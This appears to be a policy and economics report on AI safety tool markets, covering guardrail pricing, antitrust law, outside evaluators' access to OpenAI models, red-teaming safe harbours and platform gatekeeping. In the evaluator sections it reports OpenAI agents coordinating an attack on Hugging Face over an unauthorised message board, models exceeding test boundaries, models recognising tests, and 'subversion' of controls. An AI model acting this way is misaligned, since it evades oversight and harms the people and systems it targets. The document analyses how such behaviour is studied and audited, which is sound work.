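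A company's chatbot might handle a million exchanges a month, each with a 1,000-character question and a 1,000-character reply. Checking all 2 million texts would cost about $50 with Google, $300 with one Amazon filter and $760 with Microsoft. Before the price cut, Amazon's content filter would have cost $1,500. OpenAI's moderation service is free, and using it does not count towards customers' monthly limits, according to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* It is also convenient, because a programmer can add one setting to a request for a reply and OpenAI will return the reply with safety scores for both it and the question.

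Small vendors find it hard to match such prices. Superagent's cheapest paid plan costs $499 a month and includes 500 credits. Its guardrail uses one credit for each item it checks, and a red-teaming report uses all 500. The comparison is a little unfair to Superagent, since the credits can also be used for code scanning and one item may be much longer than a text unit. But a buyer who needs only a basic filter has little reason to start with Superagent.

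The table lists the main free and low-priced tools outside China. The licence information for PyRIT and Petri comes from Ecosyste.ms and SourceForge. The Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as Promptfoo's MIT licence. The information on OpenAI's open safety model comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

| Maker | Tool | Purpose | Price | Licence or form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
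| OpenAI | Moderation service | Filter | Free | Online service |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | Filter that applies the user's own rules | Free; user supplies computing | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI | Guardrails library | Checks for jailbreaks, personal data and other problems | Free; some checks call paid models | MIT |
| Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | Petri and Bloom | Evaluation | Free; user pays for model use | MIT (Petri); open source (Bloom) |
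| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | Filter | Free; user supplies computing | Llama 4 Community License |
| Microsoft | PyRIT | Red teaming | Free; user pays for model use | MIT |
| UK AI Security Institute | Inspect | Evaluation | Free; user pays for model use | MIT |
| AWS | Bedrock Guardrails | Filter | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for each main filter | Online service |
| Google Cloud | Model Armor | Filter | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million | Online service |
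| Microsoft | Azure AI Content Safety | Filter | $0.38 per 1,000 text records; limited free version | Online service |

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. A user of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes a policy, such as a gaming forum's rule against discussing cheats, and the model reasons about whether each post breaks it. OpenAI warned that this takes time and computing power, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better. In some of OpenAI's own launches, a similar internal tool used up to 16 percent of total computing power.

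Licences can also limit who can use a free tool. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, describes it as ready for commercial use under the Llama 4 licence. But the Llama 4 terms that AboutCode reproduces deny companies based in the European Union rights to "multimodal" models, which handle images as well as text. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so an EU company should get legal advice before relying on it.

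### When the better tool loses

An independent safety filter can fail against a free one even if it is better. Suppose a business already rents models from a cloud company, whose filter is worth $8,000 a year to the business and costs nothing extra. An independent filter would be worth $12,000 a year. The business would pay at most the $4,000 difference to use it instead. If each customer costs the independent vendor $5,000 a year to serve, the vendor loses money at any price the business would accept.

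The business is no worse off, because it gains 8 from the free filter and would have gained at most 7 after paying the vendor at least 5. If the free filter costs the cloud company almost nothing to run, society also does better with it, since its net benefit is about 8, compared with 7 (12 minus 5) for the vendor's tool. If the filter costs 2 to run, its net benefit falls to 6, and society would do better with the vendor's tool. The business still chooses the free filter because it doesn't pay the running costs.

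A stronger case for harm concerns people outside the transaction. If a shop's chatbot leaks customers' addresses, the customers bear much of the damage. Suppose the independent filter prevents 3 more units of this harm than the free one. Its net benefit to everyone is then 10, compared with 8 for the free filter, but the shop ignores the extra benefit to customers when it chooses. In this example, any extra benefit to outsiders above 1 makes the vendor's failure a loss to society. Competition law is a poor remedy, because forbidding free filters would leave some businesses with no filter. Making businesses liable for leaks would give them a reason to pay for the better one.

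Buyers can also misjudge a tool if its maker favours its own models, as could happen with Promptfoo. If the free filter's true value is only 3, the business would have done better to buy the independent one at any price below 9. Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the tool's results as neutral. A developer gives up little in such a transfer and removes an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI could do the same with Promptfoo's open-source tool.

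The cloud company might also raise its price after its rivals close. In the example it could charge up to 8, which would eliminate the buyer's gain. So far, though, Amazon and Microsoft have both lowered their prices. A company also can't start charging for copies it has already released under an MIT or Apache licence. The danger is greater with online services, whose owners can change the price for every customer at once.

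### Predatory pricing and tying

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out rivals. American courts apply a test the Supreme Court set in 1993 in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*. The cigarette maker Liggett accused a larger rival of selling generic cigarettes below cost to discipline Liggett. The Court held that a complainant must prove that the rival priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and was likely to recover its losses later. Liggett lost because the Court saw no realistic way for its rival to recover the losses.

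Complainants have less to prove under European law. AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, cut its prices for flour additives to punish a small English competitor that had begun selling to AKZO's customers in the plastics industry. The European Court of Justice ruled against AKZO in 1991. It held that a dominant company is presumed to abuse its position when it prices below average variable cost (the costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units produced). Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In a later case involving France Télécom, the Court confirmed that a finding of abuse doesn't require proof that the company could recover its losses.

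Free safety software seldom counts as predatory pricing under either test. Each additional download of PyRIT costs Microsoft practically nothing, so a price of zero is hardly below the variable cost. But online filters use computing power for every check, so the price of OpenAI's free moderation service could well be below its variable cost. An American complainant would still have to explain how OpenAI could later charge monopoly prices for moderation when customers could switch to Google or download OpenAI's own open model.

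In Europe, the complainant would first have to show that OpenAI was dominant in some market. The complement argument would then help OpenAI, because the AKZO presumption rests on the idea that a dominant company has no reason to sell at a loss except to remove competitors. A company has another reason if giving away a filter increases its earnings from its models. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI employees had written internally about driving a particular vendor out of business.

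A company ties two products when it uses its power over one to make buyers take the other. Tying law concerns the conditions of a sale more than its price. American courts have traditionally condemned some ties almost automatically, but in the 2001 Microsoft case an appeals court said judges should weigh the benefits and harms when a company adds software to a platform. The European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004, partly for including its media player in Windows, even though Microsoft did not charge separately for the player. In 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell a cheaper version of its office software without the Teams chat program.

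Amazon's guardrails would be a weak target for a tying claim. Customers can rent a model without them, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that they pay only for the filters they switch on. They can also apply Amazon's filters to models from OpenAI or Google. A claim would be stronger against a company that sold a popular agent platform only with its own red-teaming tool included, as OpenAI might do with Promptfoo's technology. The complainant would still need to show that the company had market power in agent platforms and that the tie had kept rival testing companies from reaching customers.

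Discounts on a whole package of security products raise a related problem. Suppose a vendor charges 100 for its firewall and 10 for its AI guardrail, but only 102 for both. In 2008, in a dispute between two hospital groups, a federal appeals court covering the western United States assigned the entire discount to the product that faced competition. That method puts the guardrail's price at 2, so the discount fails the court's test if the guardrail costs the vendor 3 to supply. A start-up that sells only guardrails would find this test easier to use than the one in *Brooke Group*, though it would have to sue to get the vendor's cost figures.

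### What independents can still sell

Free tools also help safety, because they reach people who would never have bought a test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute made the free tool Petri a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. Free tools probably help small companies and university researchers with no testing budget a great deal, and any judgement about harm to vendors has to count this benefit too.

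Some independents also give away software. Under the open-core model, a company releases a useful free program and charges for additions that large organisations need. Promptfoo worked this way before OpenAI bought it. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes a free version with every evaluation feature and a monthly limit on test attacks. Paying customers get shared dashboards, access controls, compliance reports, support and more attacks. Each attack takes computing power to generate and grade, so Promptfoo's costs rise with use. According to Cankurt's *Guardrails AI*, that company also offers a free core, under the Apache licence, and a paid service that it runs for customers.

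The model clearly attracts users, but how many of them pay is less clear. Counts from Promptfoo's founders and The Next Web suggest that perhaps one in four of Promptfoo's Fortune 500 users had the paid version, although the counts were made eight months apart. Neither Promptfoo nor OpenAI has published Promptfoo's revenue, which would show whether that was enough to sustain the company.

Acquisitions of other vendors are the best available evidence that cheap filters have not made specialists worthless. In the ten months after Amazon's price cut, security companies agreed to pay about $1.2 billion in total, counting reported prices, for Protect AI, Prompt Security, Lakera and CalypsoAI, even though they knew what Amazon charged. But a filter can be worth far more to a security company than to the start-up that made it. Check Point, which bought Lakera, already sells to more than 100,000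 organisations, according to Sacra's *Incumbents Bundling AI Security*. It can add Lakera's filter when one of them renews a contract, while Lakera had to win each customer separately.

Sacra expects engineering teams that want the deepest testing to keep buying specialist tools, and large companies that want one supplier for everything to buy from the security vendors. That seems right, and it is bad for a start-up whose product is good enough for most buyers but not much better than the cloud company's. In the earlier example, such a product might be worth 9, and the start-up could charge only 1.

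Makers of the free tools acknowledge that specialists can still be useful. Meta's *Llama Protections* advises users to combine its tools with other guardrails because no single one prevents every risk. A hospital might pay for a filter trained on medical conversations, or for phone support when the filter starts blocking legitimate questions about drug doses.

Neutrality between models helps an independent start-up compete with OpenAI much more than with a security vendor. Sacra thought that companies using several developers' models might leave Promptfoo after the OpenAI deal and switch to neutral vendors such as Protect AI or SPLX. But in 2025 Palo Alto Networks had already bought Protect AI, and Zscaler had bought SPLX. Neither buyer has a frontier model to promote, so customers can get neutral testing without buying it from an independent start-up.

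Evaluators are in a stronger position because they can use free software to produce something its makers cannot supply. According to the UK institute, Apollo said that Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. If such savings reduced the vendor's cost in the example from 5 to 3, it could charge 4 and survive. A frontier developer can run Inspect too, but it cannot provide an outsider's opinion of its own model. Apollo still needs the developer's permission to test that model before release.

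## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish?

The developer mostly decides. An evaluator can get staff and computing power from many sources, but only OpenAI can let it examine an unreleased OpenAI model or its training records. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company. The organisations got firmer rights to publish than some earlier evaluators had. But OpenAI still chose what they could see, and within three weeks it was arguing with one of them about how much access that organisation had.

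### Levels of access

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, on the same terms as any customer | The product can fail in a particular way |
| Early access | A model before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold, while there is still time to change them |
| Internal reasoning or weights | The text in which the model reasons, or the numbers that make up the model | Whether the model behaved well for a bad reason, such as recognising a test |
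| Embedded work | Training records, monitoring systems and staff inside the company | Whether the developer's own safety practices and claims hold up |

Anyone with an ordinary account can prove that a chatbot gives dangerous advice by getting it to do so. A tester who fails to get such advice has proved little, because another tester might succeed, and the developer can change the model or its filters the next day.

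Early access lets an evaluator find problems before the public encounters them. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test. Testing a model with weaker safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the software through which a model uses tools and works through long tasks. The guide matters because a poor harness can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI found that the choice of harness materially changed GPT-5.5's measured performance in cybersecurity tests.

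An outside test is less useful if the developer changes the safeguards afterward. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protection against cyber misuse, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. But the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

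Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a privately administered benchmark in which Google, the model's developer, could not see the prompts.

A model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, may show that it suspected a test. METR received the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to a model's weights also lets interpretability researchers look for deception that the text doesn't mention. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that tests without such access are useful as a first check, but argues for deeper access when the concern is that a model may be deceptive.

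An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can examine the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late for some dangers. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the risk during that time depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

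Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. In its account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

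Readers of a safety report need to know what kind of access the evaluators had. AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. According to MINT, AVERI's founding paper, which has 47 co-authors, argues that credible audits depend on deep access.

### OpenAI's November agreements

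Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators the access of an employee. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. His promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord but didn't mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

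METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and it can accidentally reward cheating. METR can sample copies of the model saved at different stages, read the monitoring records and set its own priorities, though only within that run. OpenAI also recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring of models, and the two have provisionally agreed to another such test.

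Goodfire's job is closer to consulting. It will use its interpretability platform to help monitor and debug training runs. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of it. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an outside audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce judges whether OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read raw chains of thought and transcripts from earlier tests. OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment.

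If Transluce wants to see more, it has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to allow it. But Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly if that fails.

Transluce controls the content of its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The committee will receive the complete version. So if Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, the committee would learn about it but the public would not. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face problem arose during development.

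### Apollo's terms

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI makes four claims for Apollo to check:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
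- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific claims like these, which give the evaluator something definite to disprove. One clear attempt at subversion inside OpenAI would refute the claim about internal use. Finding none would support the claim only if Apollo had searched a large enough share of the records, so a narrow scope makes a reassuring result much less informative.

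Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one covering the other three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. But the evidence for unfavourable findings will often be confidential, so readers may be unable to check a worrying conclusion.

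The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI dropped a test after a model kept failing it. Apollo can publish the claim if it finds independent proof, such as a record of the change. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and say how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

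This rule is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over facts that exist only in people's memories.

These terms still give Apollo more freedom than METR had in June. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. In October, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic's earlier pledge of access had evidently not settled what evaluators could publish.

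OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. But the delay needs a firm end date, or a developer could hold back embarrassing findings indefinitely.

### The argument over scope

The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

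OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomed credible partners doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow, but he also thought OpenAI was backing away from a much stronger promise. His view seems fair, because six weeks with a few models is far more than most outsiders get, though still well short of employee-like access.

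In September, GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, recommended a more demanding standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and should cover alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do. The four November agreements address alignment and monitoring, but none focuses on permissions. They are also pilots, so OpenAI would have to renew or replace them to provide continuous scrutiny.

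In early December Apollo complained that OpenAI was narrowing even the agreed work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

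Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen access later. But OpenAI's announcement promised models and training checkpoints, both in the plural, for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is offering less than it announced. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo. Its researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

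### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had already taken a strict line on sharing information with outsiders, dismissing three members of its safety team about three weeks after Altman's pledge. The three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who broke its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

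Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the researchers shared and whether they had an approved way to raise the same concern. A company that trains powerful models has good reason to punish leaks. But employees often know which official records are incomplete, and those who remain may now be less willing to talk to an evaluator, even when the rules allow it.

Apollo's agreement doesn't remove that worry. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report would therefore have to tell Apollo with OpenAI's knowledge.

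In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two testing partners in which models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. These security problems are an argument for careful security, which embedding evaluators can provide. GovAI notes that evaluators on a developer's premises can get deeper access under stronger controls. The incidents are a weaker argument for limiting conversations with staff, because those carry no risk of a model escaping a test.

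### Bargaining power

An evaluator has little bargaining power because it needs a particular developer more than the developer needs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessment is worth 10 to each side. If the talks fail, the developer can hire another respected evaluator and still gain 8, but the evaluator can test only the public product, which is worth 1 to it. The evaluator would lose 9 and the developer only 2, so the evaluator will usually accept poor terms.

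Apollo has an extra reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because the two have already done several studies together. Even without any threat from OpenAI, an evaluator that expects to ask for access to the next model may soften what it writes about the current one.

Public promises help the weaker side. After Altman's pledge, a failed pilot would embarrass OpenAI, and Apollo could cause that embarrassment by using its right to describe its limits. Meinke's complaint was an early use of this pressure. Chen's annoyed reply suggests that the complaint had some effect, but also that an evaluator can't apply such pressure very often without damaging the relationship.

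Common standards could help more. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If every respected evaluator insisted on the same minimum, the developer in the example could no longer hire a more compliant one. Its best alternative might then be internal testing, worth perhaps 3, and it would lose 7 instead of 2 by walking away.

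The developer's control over access also favours established evaluators. OpenAI chose four organisations that already had a reputation. A new venture without a reputation has to build one by testing products that are already public.

### Testing without permission

Terms of service make even that kind of testing risky. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, forbade users from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a red teamer tries to do. A developer can close a researcher's account for breaking such a rule, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

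Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

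To address the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, the proposal makes protection depend on conduct. It would protect someone who finds a way to extract instructions for a weapon and reports it privately, but not someone who sells the method. Developers would still have trouble telling the two apart during an attack and would suspend some researchers by mistake, which is why the appeal matters.

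*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for researchers to report flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than ordinary security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected company. A trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one developer can leave the others vulnerable.

Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI encourages good-faith security research and pays for vulnerability reports through a bug bounty. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited testers for jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

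Invitation-only programmes let the developer choose who may test, so they do little for an unknown venture. A promise that covered all good-faith researchers would help more, and it would burden a developer much less than letting outsiders into its offices. But it would protect only tests of public products. A researcher could safely show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but would still need the developer's permission to find out whether the chatbot's training had caused the problem.

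## Do platforms in the US and Europe keep safer AI products from reaching users?

Platforms can keep safer AI products from reaching users, but there is little evidence that they have targeted those products in particular. In January 2026 Meta barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and a US court has ruled that Google illegally used default placements to protect its search monopoly. The products known to have been affected were search engines and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The closest example involving a safety product is an older dispute over parental-control apps, which did not use the kind of AI discussed here.

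### Why a safer product can lose

Platforms shape choices mainly by making one product easier to reach than another. A default is what people get if they do nothing, such as the assistant that opens when someone holds down a phone's power button. App stores determine which apps people can easily find and install. Messaging services can list an assistant alongside a user's friends. Mistral, the French model developer, told the Italian Competition Authority (2025) that an assistant built into a familiar service becomes people's natural starting point, as happened with web browsers.

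Cloud marketplaces play a similar role for businesses. Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with their cloud provider, and some marketplace purchases count towards it. They can therefore buy a guardrail there with money they have already committed, but would need a new budget to buy one elsewhere.

Safety products are also hard to sell because buyers can't easily tell how safe a product is before they choose it. Suppose a homework assistant that responds well to a distressed child is worth €4 a month more to parents than an ordinary one, and costs €2 more to run. Four companies claim to sell such an assistant, but only one does. Parents who can't tell them apart would pay on average only €1 extra, so the honest company can't cover the additional €2. A certificate that parents trusted would help, as would an app store that checked the claims itself, but opening the store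 to more companies would not.

A platform's own product is not always the safest choice. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through its Family Link service. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated that version high risk, judging it to be largely the adult product with extra safety features. Google disputed the rating. Parents can turn Gemini off, but a rival must first persuade them to look for an alternative.

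### Meta and WhatsApp

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. A restaurant can use it to take orders, and from 2023 chatbot makers used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned companies whose main offering on WhatsApp was AI. The ban applied immediately to newcomers, while existing services had until 15 January 2026. Restaurants could keep their ordering bots, and Meta AI remained available through its own button in the app.

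The ban affected large companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and some small ones. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, had started on messaging apps and later launched its own app. Poke, from the Californian start-up Interaction, drafts replies and reschedules meetings from inside a chat. It has no separate app, and Interaction argued that one would spoil the product.

According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to dominate consumer messaging in Europe and to be abusing that position by denying outsiders access to a service it had built for them and previously let them use. The Commission feared lasting damage because the market for AI assistants was still young. Meta's chief executive had given this concern some support in April 2025, when he told investors that people would find it harder to switch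 assistants once one had learned about them.

OpenAI and Meta disagree about how much WhatsApp matters to chatbot makers. When Luzia tried to move its users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, it lost 50 to 60 percent of its monthly users. OpenAI told the Italian authority that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that very few moved to the app when encouraged. Meta replied that Gemini already reached 24 to 26 million Italians through Android phones, and that Claude and Grok had never been on WhatsApp. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* reports that Meta also rejects the assumption that the interface is a key distribution channel for chatbots.

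Meta's examples show that a company with a famous product or its own platform can do without WhatsApp, but not that Luzia or Poke could. The ban could therefore remove the small companies most likely to try something different, even if several strong chatbots remain in the market. Interaction also warned that losing WhatsApp would make it harder to raise money, which is how a kill zone might begin.

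Italy was the first to act, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms immediately, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). The Commission, which was investigating the terms in the rest of the European Economic Area, sent Meta formal objections in February. In March Meta offered to readmit rivals for one year if they paid a fee, as described in Newswav's *EU warns Meta WhatsApp AI fee breaches antitrust rules, orders rollback*. The Commission considered the fee so high that it was equivalent to the ban. For example, a hypothetical fee of 5 cents a reply would cost a chatbot maker €30 a month for a user who received 20 replies a day, which few free assistants could afford.

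On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission had by then extended its case to Italy, so the Italian authority closed its own (MLex, 2026, *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case*). The full decision came out in October, while the main investigation was still under way.

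Meta said it would appeal, and there is a precedent in its favor. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes how in 2001 a European court suspended a similar temporary order against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later withdrew the order.

Another uncertainty is whether the Commission must eventually prove that chatbot makers can't do without WhatsApp. Steptoe expects this question to be decisive. But in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, that refusing access to a platform can be illegal even if rivals could manage without it, provided the owner did not build the platform only for itself. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that WhatsApp's business interface fits this description well. If so, the Commission's task is much easier,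 because Meta's evidence about Gemini and Claude would no longer defeat the case.

The order helps both small and large rivals. Interaction said it was "very happy" in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). Meta complained to PYMNTS that a French bakery paying to take croissant orders would be subsidising OpenAI. The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI can afford to pay and had offered to share the costs. But Meta had made these messages free in November 2024. Before that, Luzia's bill had risen from about $5,000 a month to over $1 million in little more than a year. A moderate fee might therefore have been workable, but the Commission considered the fee Meta proposed in March far from moderate.

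Makers of specialised products may have gained less. The October ban covered any company whose main offering was AI, and Meta alone decided what counted. The Commission's order protects general-purpose assistants. A company with a reading tutor for children could have fallen under the ban but would find it harder to rely on the order.

### Google and Gemini

The US case against Google began with web search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. The contracts deprived rival search engines of users and of the data they needed to improve their results.

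Gemini was not part of that violation, but it became relevant when Mehta chose a remedy, because he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. In 2025, a Google executive testified that the company was paying Samsung to preinstall Gemini on its phones. An executive from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, testified that Motorola's contract with Google had prevented Motorola from making Perplexity the default assistant.

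In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to get the Play Store, or stop them from offering a rival assistant too. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors. But Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, and he let Google keep paying for placement. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year so that rivals could compete for them every year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

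OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity probably gained most, because they can afford to bid for a place on phones. Apple and other phone makers kept a valuable source of income. Small ventures gained much less. At a hypothetical $2 per phone, preinstalling an assistant on 10 million phones would cost $20 million, more than Promptfoo raised in its largest funding round. A company selling a safer assistant for children could be outbid every year, even if no one excluded it.

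### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", a fixed list of duties that the Commission can enforce without first proving an abuse of dominance. The Act covers both WhatsApp and Android, but Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta. Steptoe explains that none of the listed duties fitted the case. For example, the Act requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service.

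The Act is more useful on phones. Gatekeepers must let users change their default virtual assistant, and must give outside developers free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how the access rule applies to the Android features available to Gemini, and whether chatbot makers are entitled to Google's search data.

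Free access to those features could help a small venture more than the American remedy would. A privacy-protecting assistant that users could summon by voice, as they can Gemini, would be a more practical alternative even if its maker could not pay for preinstallation. Users would still have to find it and decide to trust it.

### Makers of safer products

These cases involve almost no companies that market their products as safer. The Italian authority names eight rival assistants on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Luzia and Poke, and treats them all as general-purpose. Three of the companies behind them took part in the proceedings, and none argued that its assistant was safer than Meta's.

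Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, made a more relevant complaint when it sued Apple in June 2025 over App Store rules and fees. Shortly afterward, it launched Lumo, an AI assistant that promises not to keep records of conversations. Proton argued that Apple's commission falls hardest on companies that protect privacy. Apple takes no commission on advertising income, but it takes up to 30 percent of subscription payments made through the store, or up to €3 on a €10 subscription. This disadvantage is real, although the commission is not aimed at privacy products and sellers can avoid some of it by taking payments elsewhere.

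The clearest case of a platform restricting safety products predates today's chatbots. Apple launched its own Screen Time controls in 2018. The New York Times found in April 2019 that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps for limiting screen time or supervising children. Apple said the apps could expose children's data because they used a tool designed for companies to manage employees' phones. Two months later it allowed parental-control apps to use the tool under strict privacy conditions. Russia's competition authority later ruled against Apple and fined it about $12 million.

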